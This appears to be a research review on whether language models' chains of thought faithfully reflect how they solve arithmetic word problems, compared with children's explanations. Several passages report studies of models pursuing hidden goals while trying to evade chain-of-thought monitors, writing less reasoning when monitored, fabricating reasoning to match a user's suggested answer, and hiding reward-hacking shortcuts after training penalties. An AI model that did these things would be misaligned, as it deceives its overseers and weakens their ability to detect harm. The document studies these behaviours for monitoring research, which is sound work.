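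A model's written steps may be faithful even if it gives the same answer without them. A child who knows that 12 − 4 = 8 can truthfully write it down without needing to write it to get the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without steps when they already strongly favoured it, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common when their preference was weak. The researchers therefore caution against treating an unchanged answer as a direct sign of unfaithfulness. The truncation test measures whether a model needs its steps, which is related to, but separate from, whether those steps are faithful.

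### A model that described carrying the one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation with its internal activity in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku from simpler elements, each responding to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 9. They then traced which elements contributed to an answer and checked the result by suppressing some of them in the original model.

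When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at the same time. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, but it developed its own way of adding during training. Its reply resembles the plausible reasons that Nisbett and Wilson described. Siegler and Stern's pupils also claimed to use a standard method when they had used another.

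However, the model wrote this explanation after giving the answer, so it was not a chain of thought. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it could have used the written 1 when adding the tens. The text would then have shown the order of the steps accurately, but not how the model added 6 and 9. People's reports have the same gap when they remember the answer to a sum but don't know how they remembered it.

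Steps written before an answer can mislead too. In another example, the researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find a cosine that would give that answer.

These examples are unusually direct evidence, but they are few. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute model they used captures only part of what the original model does. The addition study therefore shows that a model can misdescribe its arithmetic, but not how often this happens.

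### When a model cannot do without written steps

One reply to these findings is that when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without written steps, those steps must be part of how it reaches the answer. A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as a child writes a carried digit above a sum and then adds it in.

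Lanham and colleagues found evidence that models rely more on written steps when a problem is harder for them. They had models of different sizes add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and compared the answers with and without written steps. The steps changed the answer more often when there were more numbers to add, and less often for larger models. The algebra word problems fit this explanation, since the model could solve only 28% of them without steps.

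In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) gave models hidden goals that required difficult reasoning and tested whether they could pursue those goals without revealing them in their written reasoning. The models could do this only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor.

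Chen and colleagues found that models acknowledged hints less often on a harder set of questions, which seems to contradict this reply. But a hint that gives the answer removes the need to work it out. Even if the question is hard, choosing the option that a professor favours is easy, so the model can do that without writing anything. The reply applies to computations that a model carries out, and a model given a hard question may not carry one out.

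Arcuschin and colleagues give an example of this from a university mathematics competition. The problem is to find the whole numbers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n, but its response included no such examination. Its final answer was correct.

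The researchers call such steps unfaithful illogical shortcuts. In a separate conversation, the same model labeled the step clearly invalid. When models retried problems on which they had taken a shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with 18.8% for problems overall, so the shortcuts weren't just random errors. Reasoning models used them less than other models did, which fits the view that longer written work contains more of the computation.

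The argument from necessity also applies only to intermediate results, not to the choice of operation, which a model may make before it writes a line such as "12 + 4 = 16".

### Strong models need written steps less often

Models need written steps for fewer and fewer problems. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by how long people take to solve problems that a model gets right 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. That time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and for the best models it had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

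GPT-6 Astra then far exceeded that trend. The researchers had predicted that models might pass a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this model's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the test problems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reached a similar result with mathematics problems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. According to the institute's figures, reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out steps, solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it had solved problems that take those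 students about 6 minutes.

A school word problem takes far less time than that, so the strongest models rarely need a chain of thought to solve one. They may still use the chain of thought when they write one, just as a person who could add 36 and 59 mentally might do it on paper and rely on what they wrote. But researchers can no longer assume that the written steps contain the computation just because the problem has several steps. To find out, they would have to run truncation and inserted-error tests on the particular model.

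Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied what affects monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). A chain of thought can be useful for this without being a full explanation.

Wang and colleagues used two indirect measures: a model's ability to reason without written steps and its ability to control what it writes. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without written steps, as were models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase a model's control over its written steps. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models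 become more intelligent.

According to OpenAI's account, quoted in The Stack, GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are shorter, often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and are more often nearly empty. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier study by OpenAI researchers, found that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. It also found that reading the reasoning was more effective than looking only at a model's actions, so even incomplete explanations were useful.

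### Models that change what they write

The UK institute also told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The solution to a word problem is much shorter, so leaving something out should be easier there. Because these models were told to leave things out, the results don't show how often models do so without being told.

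According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they learned they were being monitored. Kirk and Ashcraft similarly found that people's reports depend on what the researcher tells them. But a model's chain of thought can also affect its answer, so writing less might change how the model solves the problem.

Developers can also change the text by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a good score in a way the developers did not intend, and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's longer report on the model's safety, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

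During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough calculation, if the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Most of the change would have come from additional shortcuts the model didn't mention, so a reader who counted only the suspicious words would have thought the model was improving.

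Google also looked at a comparable run in which the part of training that gave the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

Accidentally grading a model's reasoning during training doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI discovered that it had done this with several models, and concluded that it was unlikely to have made them substantially harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly convincing, and the reviewer wrote that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had caused. The effect probably depends on how strongly the training rewards or penalises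 particular words.

Children face a similar pressure when a teacher gives marks for working. A pupil who loses marks for writing "I guessed" may keep guessing but learn to write a calculation. The working would then look better but reveal less about how the pupil solved the problem.

### Comparing a child's report with a chain of thought

A child usually explains an answer after reaching it. If a child answers 8 and then says "I took 4 from 12", the explanation cannot have affected the answer. A model's chain of thought, however, can be part of the process that produces the answer. For example, the model may get the 8 from a line it has already written, such as "12 − 4 = 8".

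The timing matters more than whether the solver is a child or a model, because both can produce either kind of explanation.

| Solver | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Working on paper, thinking aloud | Reply to "How did you get that?" |
| Model | Chain of thought | Reply to "How did you get that?" |

A child's written working is therefore the closest equivalent to a chain of thought, because a child who writes down the result of one step can use it in the next without having to remember it. Thinking aloud is less similar because, according to Ericsson and Simon, it reports thoughts that the child would have had anyway. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the one is comparable to the replies that Siegler and Stern's pupils gave after each problem.

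Researchers can test a chain of thought more thoroughly than a child's working. They can delete a line, change a number or restart from the same point repeatedly, and the model will have no memory of earlier attempts. If they changed a child's "12 − 4 = 8" to "12 − 4 = 9", the child may remember writing 8. Researchers could instead ask children to continue another pupil's unfinished working that contains a mistake, but the children might trust it less than their own.

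To compare children and models fairly, researchers would need the same kind of explanation from both. If they interview children after the answer but read what models write before it, a difference in how accurate the explanations are may come from the timing alone. They could have both write out their working before answering, then ask both how they reached the answer, and compare each explanation with the solver's answers to altered versions of the problem.

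## What do distractor problems show about the chain of thought?

Suppose a language model answers 5 to the marble problem, in which Mia has 12 marbles, 4 more than Ben, and her bag has 3 pockets. Its chain of thought explains that Ben must have fewer marbles than Mia. Children sometimes get such problems wrong because they combine the numbers without working out the situation. The model's wrong answer isn't enough to conclude that it did the same, or that its explanation played no part in the answer.

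A wrong answer alone doesn't show that a model's chain of thought is unfaithful. A child who answers 5 has probably worked out the comparison and then subtracted the pockets as well, but a model can make the same mistake for a different reason. If the model's written steps show the subtraction, they could be an accurate record of poor reasoning. To show unfaithfulness, researchers need evidence that the distractor affected the answer and that the written steps leave out or misdescribe this effect.

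### Four combinations of text and answer

The table gives an example of each combination. The examples are only illustrations, because a single response doesn't show whether the pockets affected the answer.

| | The pockets affect the answer | The pockets do not affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The written steps use the pockets | "12 − 4 = 8, and 8 − 3 = 5." Answer: 5 | "12 ÷ 3 = 4 marbles per pocket. Ben has 12 − 4 = 8." Answer: 8 |
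| The written steps do not use the pockets | "The pockets don't matter. Ben has 4 fewer marbles than Mia." Answer: 5 | "Ben has 12 − 4 = 8." Answer: 8 |

The chain of thought is clearly misleading if it ignores or dismisses the irrelevant detail about pockets when that detail changes the answer. If the chain of thought uses the detail but the answer doesn't depend on it, a reader would overestimate the detail's influence, although the answer may be correct.

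Some GSM-DC solutions with a wrong path but a correct answer may be of this second kind. But Yang and colleagues checked only which quantities appeared in the text, not whether the answers depended on them, and some of the answers were probably correct by chance.

### When the text shows the mistake

The best-known distractor failures are visible in the chain of thought. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis in its written solution and answered 185. That step is unsound, but it isn't evidence that the chain of thought is unfaithful.

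It is easy to find wrong answers in which the written steps use a number that appears only in the distractor. Qu and Gomes (2026) collected 720 of them from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. These answers would be evidence that the chain of thought is unfaithful only if further tests showed that the written steps hadn't led to them.

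Even if the line "8 − 3 = 5" accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, it doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the pockets' role or guessed that the question writer wanted them included.

### Distractors in pictures

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how often vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, mention a distractor. They added true but irrelevant information to the pictures in 506 questions, many of them mathematical. People checked that the correct answers stayed the same. The table gives the results for four of the ten models, in percent.

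| Model | Correct without distractor | Correct with distractor | Correct answers that mention it | Wrong answers that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 13.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | 84.8 | 83.6 | 35.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking (reasoning model) | 85.0 | 81.0 | 32.2 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 9.1 | 53.4 |

All the models mentioned the distractor more often when they were wrong. The researchers also compared six reasoning models, each with a counterpart it was built from or released alongside. Five of the six mentioned distractors more often than their counterparts, and the sixth mentioned them equally often. All six lost more accuracy than their counterparts. However, longer answers have more room to mention anything, so some of the extra mentions may be harmless.

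Sun and colleagues conclude that distractors often enter the models' reasoning and lead to wrong answers. The results fit that explanation, but a distractor that appears in the reasoning didn't necessarily cause the error. A model may mention more of the picture, including the distractor, when it is already likely to get the question wrong.

A model can leave the distractor unmentioned and get the problem wrong for some other reason. Almost half of GPT-5's wrong answers didn't mention the distractor. But GPT-5 got 18% of the questions wrong even without distractors and 22% wrong with them, so many of these errors probably had nothing to do with the added information. Researchers need to change the distractor itself to find out whether it affects the answer.

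### Changing 3 pockets to 7

The correct answer to the marble problem doesn't depend on the number of pockets. If that number changes from 3 to 7, a solver who ignores the pockets will still answer 8, while one who subtracts them will answer 1 instead of 5. The table shows the answers that other strategies would produce.

| What the solver does | 3 pockets | 7 pockets |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the relation right, leaves out the pockets | 8 | 8 |
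| Gets the relation right, also subtracts the pockets | 5 | 1 |
| Adds because of "more", leaves out the pockets | 16 | 16 |
| Adds every number | 19 | 23 |
| Subtracts the pockets instead of the difference | 9 | 5 |

An answer of 5 suggests that the solver subtracted both 4 and 3 from 12 in the version with 3 pockets, but only 7 in the version with 7 pockets. If the solver answers 5 in both versions, neither strategy explains both answers, so the number of pockets probably didn't produce them.

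*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) formalises this kind of comparison for word problems. It treats a model's answers before and after a change as two probability distributions and measures the effect of the change as the distance between them.

Suppose a model answers a problem with 3 pockets 100 times, giving the correct answer, 8, in 60 attempts, 5 in 30 and something else in 10. With 7 pockets, it answers 1 instead of 5 in 30 attempts, and its other answers are the same. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would find no effect, because it is 60% both times. But the change from 5 to 1 is strong evidence that the model was using the number of pockets.

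Changing the number can miss other effects of the sentence. In Shi and colleagues' soap problem, a model left out the irrelevant number but made a new mistake with the irrelevant sentence included. Researchers should therefore also delete the sentence about the pockets, or replace it with one of equal length without a number. They also need a control edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the colour of the bag, to measure how much the answers shift with any change of wording.

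*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses a similar test with hints. The researchers trained models on arithmetic problems whose hints were correct 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% just by following them. They then altered the hints to see whether the hints influenced the models' answers or the models only mentioned them. The test is easier to interpret with a distractor, because a model may have good reason to use a hint that is usually right.

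### Does the answer follow the written step?

Once researchers know that the number of pockets affects the answer, they can test whether it does so through the written steps. Suppose the model has written "12 − 4 = 8. 8 − 3 = 5." The researchers change the number of pockets in the problem from 3 to 7, keep these steps unchanged and ask for the answer immediately. If the model answers 5, it is relying on the written steps. If it answers 1, the number of pockets is affecting the answer independently of those steps.

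Inserted-error and truncation tests also work on distractor problems. If researchers change the last line of the chain of thought to "8 − 2 = 6" and the model answers 6, it used that line. If they delete the line and the model still answers 5, it didn't need the line to make the mistake.

The clearest evidence of unfaithfulness would come from a chain of thought that never uses the pockets. Suppose a model has written "The pockets don't matter. Ben has 4 fewer marbles than Mia." If researchers change the pockets but keep this text fixed, and the answer moves from 5 to 1, the text leaves out what produced the answer.

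A model may respond to edited reasoning text differently from how it used the text it wrote itself. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text editing with activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. They used chains of two to six invented facts, each leading to the next, and the model wrote down the result of each step. For every step they prepared an alternative result, so they knew which final answer should follow from it.

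When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the written step, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B changed to the predicted answer 88% of the time. When they left the text alone and replaced only the model's internal activity at that step, a method called patching, the model changed to that answer 77% of the time. It did so 11% of the time when they put the same activity in a random place. They conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on written steps. Part of the difference may come from the limits of patching, since patching the original fact in the prompt changed the answer only 83% of the time.

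The difference was 20 percentage points for chains of two facts and 7 points for chains of six. This is a reason for caution with school word problems, most of which need only a few steps. But looking up facts is simpler than deciding which facts matter, so the difference could be much larger or smaller for distractor problems.

### Leaving out wrong answers

Many faithfulness tests use only problems the model answered correctly. This is a serious limitation here, because distractor failures are wrong answers.

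Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this choice can distort a result. Let C be 1 if the model's original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if its answer changes as it should after an edit and 0 otherwise. The score for correct answers alone differs from the score for all answers by

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

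where the covariance Cov(A, C) is positive if the answer tends to follow the edit more often on problems the model originally solved.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, and its answer follows the edit on 72 of those 80 and on 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. The score is 72/80 = 90% for the correct answers and 82/100 = 82% overall, a gap of 8 points. The covariance is 0.72 − 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.064, and dividing it by 0.80 gives the same gap.

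Pan and Pan found a gap in this direction for all four models they tested on arithmetic. For GLM-5.3, the gap was 7.4 points, and differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of it, so harder problems explain part of the gap.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also used only correct solutions in the required format. This left 224 of 250 problems for Qwen3-4B but only 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Their figures therefore describe only these solutions and could be too high for the models' solutions overall.

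### What a small model encodes before it writes

If a model selects an unneeded quantity before it writes anything, its chain of thought can show the resulting calculation but not why the model selected that quantity. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this in a small model they trained from scratch on computer-generated word problems. A problem might define how many film studios a school has, how many backpacks each studio has, and several other quantities that the question doesn't require. The training solutions calculated only the quantities needed.

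The model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and almost never calculated anything unnecessary. To do this, it had to pick out the relevant quantities. Ye and colleagues looked for signs of this in the model's internal activity using a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from that activity. They kept the model's weights fixed, gave it a problem and the name of one quantity, and trained the probe to predict whether the solution needed that quantity.

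The probe was right at least 94% of the time at the end of the problem, before the model started writing its solution. It did much worse on a model with random internal values, so the probe hadn't simply learned to solve the problems itself.

The model's rare unnecessary steps, which are especially relevant to distractors, appeared mostly when the researchers took a generated problem and asked about a different quantity. Before the model began an otherwise correct solution, the probe had already wrongly classified between half and five-sixths of the unnecessary quantities in it as needed, depending on the set of problems. Many of these steps were therefore not just random slips in writing out the solution.

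Before it had seen the question, the model also encoded which quantities depended on which others, including quantities the solution didn't need. Ye and colleagues contrast this with people, who typically work backwards from the question and often overlook the other quantities.

These results may not carry over to chatbots. The model was trained on only one artificial kind of problem, and every training solution left out unneeded quantities. Ye and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o also calculated unnecessary quantities, but they couldn't examine those models' internal activity.

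### The limits of probes and attention weights

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) makes this point and uses activation patching to test whether the information affects the output. Ye and colleagues found that their probe readings matched the model's later mistakes, which makes it more likely that the model used this information. But they didn't change the information to see whether the written steps changed with it.

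Attention weights have a similar limitation. They determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. *Lost in the Noise* examined them in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on simple questions with irrelevant details, such as a 46% probability that a cat and a dog have certain weights. The model's attention to such details was much higher when it answered incorrectly.

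Paying more attention to the irrelevant details may have caused the model's errors, or the model may have done so because it was already confused. The researchers also note that a model may attend to a distractor to identify and dismiss it. A child who rereads the sentence about the pockets might also be confused, or might be ruling the sentence out.

Strong attention to an input may even have almost no effect on a network's predictions. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a network that gather information from elsewhere in its input. TabPFN is a network for tables of data, not a language model. Two heads in its first layer focused equally narrowly on particular inputs, but removing one changed the predictions a lot, while removing the other barely changed them.

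### Changing the internal activity

Qu and Gomes provide the most direct evidence so far on how distractors cause errors in a large language model. They wrote a new set of problems like those in GSM-NoOp and tested Llama 3.3 70B on them. For each problem, they also wrote a control version whose added sentence contained the same number and was the same length, but was only a neutral description.

The analysis used 346 pairs in which the model solved the control version but failed on the one with the distractor. Both versions contained the irrelevant number, so a solver that simply used every number would have failed on both. The model seems to have responded to the meaning of the distractor sentence. For example, it might have taken "five of them were smaller" as a reason to subtract.

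The researchers then ran the model on the distractor version and replaced its internal activity for the problem text with activity from the control version. Llama 3.3 70B processes each token through 80 layers in turn, and they made the replacement at different layers. They measured how far this restored the probability of the right answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The effect was 1.00 up to layer 22 but only 0.10 by layer 36, so the distractor seems to interfere with the answer between those layers. In separate experiments on problems without distractors, the same layers appeared to select the operations, while later ones filled in the numbers and calculated the result.

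Qu and Gomes also examined the model just before it began a sentence that used the distractor. They identified 134 attention heads that drew on the distractor and made such a sentence less likely, and 163 that made it more likely. Doubling the output of the 134 heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers. Doubling 135 random heads corrected 19%, so the choice of heads accounted for about 32 points of the improvement.

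Doubling the other 163 heads also corrected 33% of the wrong answers, although those heads had seemed to encourage the mistake. Qu and Gomes explain that they had measured only each head's direct influence on one word, whereas doubling its output affects the whole solution. The heads aren't specific to distractors, since the model solved only 2% of the ordinary problems it had previously solved when both groups were switched off. The random heads came from different layers, so the comparison doesn't show that the selected heads matter more than others in the same layers.

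The distractors also affected the model when it had to answer without writing any steps, so this mistake doesn't require a chain of thought. When the model does write "8 − 3 = 5", the line may accurately show which operation it selected without showing what led to that selection. But the layers run again for every token, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had planned the whole solution before it started writing.

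### Why does the keyword gap grow with written steps?

*Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* found that step-by-step prompting usually widened the gap between consistent and inconsistent problems. One possible reason is that once a model has written a biased step, such as "12 + 4 = 16", later steps can build on the 16. Alternatively, as suggested earlier, the bias may be equally strong in direct answers but harder to see because their accuracy is low.

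A simple calculation illustrates the second explanation. Suppose a model chooses the right operations for 80% of consistent problems and 50% of inconsistent ones. If it calculates correctly 20% of the time, it solves 16% of the consistent problems and 10% of the inconsistent ones, a gap of 6 points. If written steps raise its calculation accuracy to 90%, it solves 72% and 45%, a gap of 27 points. The gap grows even though the model chooses operations exactly as before.

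Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, found evidence that written steps mainly help with calculation. They asked models to solve GSM8K problems, to write the required expression without calculating it, and to calculate a given expression. The table shows how much step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy, averaged over four models.

| Task | Gain in percentage points |
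|---|---|
| Solve the whole problem | 62.8 |
| Calculate a given expression | 58.7 |
| Write the expression, with numbers in the problem | 17.6 |
| Write the expression, with letters in place of numbers | 6.7 |

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) also fits the view that a bias can be present before the model writes its chain of thought. The researchers switched off internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it used a chain of thought, and this had a similar effect on both kinds of answer. Switching off features that were active only with the chain of thought made almost no further difference. But the study did not test misleading keywords.

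Better calculation probably isn't the whole explanation. In the example above, the model solves 62.5% as many inconsistent problems as consistent ones, however well it calculates. But in all ten LLaMA2, Mistral and Mixtral models tested, this ratio fell when the models wrote out their steps, so writing the steps may also have made them more likely to follow the keyword.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking models only for the expression, with and without written reasoning. If a model writes "12 + 4" equally often either way, the bias exists without the reasoning. They could also insert "So Ben has 4 fewer marbles than Mia" into the reasoning of a model that usually answers 16. If its answer changed to 8, that would show that written reasoning can correct the bias, and a wrong sentence might also cause it.

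### Do language models have a situation model?

Ye and colleagues' model produces text token by token, yet it internally encoded how the quantities in a problem depended on one another, including quantities it didn't need. These dependencies are a large part of what a situation model is supposed to contain, so the finding weighs against Strohmaier and colleagues' claim that a program which produces text this way never builds one.

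The evidence from larger models is less clear. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B selected an operation in its middle layers and applied it to the numbers a few layers later, without writing any steps. When they copied the activity for "x − y" into a problem that required 5 + 3, the answer changed from 8 to 2. The model evidently represented subtraction separately from the numbers.

But a solver can represent an operation without understanding the situation. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, "buys" calls for addition and "eats" for subtraction. A solver that had only learned to associate those verbs with those operations would also pass this test. Ye and colleagues' examples have a similar weakness. Each sentence defines a quantity in terms of others, as in "12 more than the sum" of two quantities, so "more" always calls for addition.

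Distractor errors don't settle the question either, because a solver can represent the situation correctly and still choose a calculation that includes the pockets. This possibility fits the results of Qu and Gomes, who trace the distractor's effect to the choice of operations rather than to an earlier failure to represent the problem. They switched off the heads they had identified and examined a sample of the resulting errors on ordinary problems. In 91% of the sample, the solution reflected a correct reading of the problem but had wrong or missing operations. When they switched off random heads instead, the figure was 10%.

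A stronger test would use several questions about the same marbles. In the original problem, Mia has more marbles and Ben has 8. Researchers could look for internal activity that represents who has more in both wordings, "Mia has 4 more marbles than Ben" and "Ben has 4 fewer marbles than Mia", and then reverse that activity. If the model has a situation model, it should now answer that Ben has more marbles and that he has 16. If it has stored only an operation, reversing that operation could change 8 to 16 but should not change its answer about who has more.
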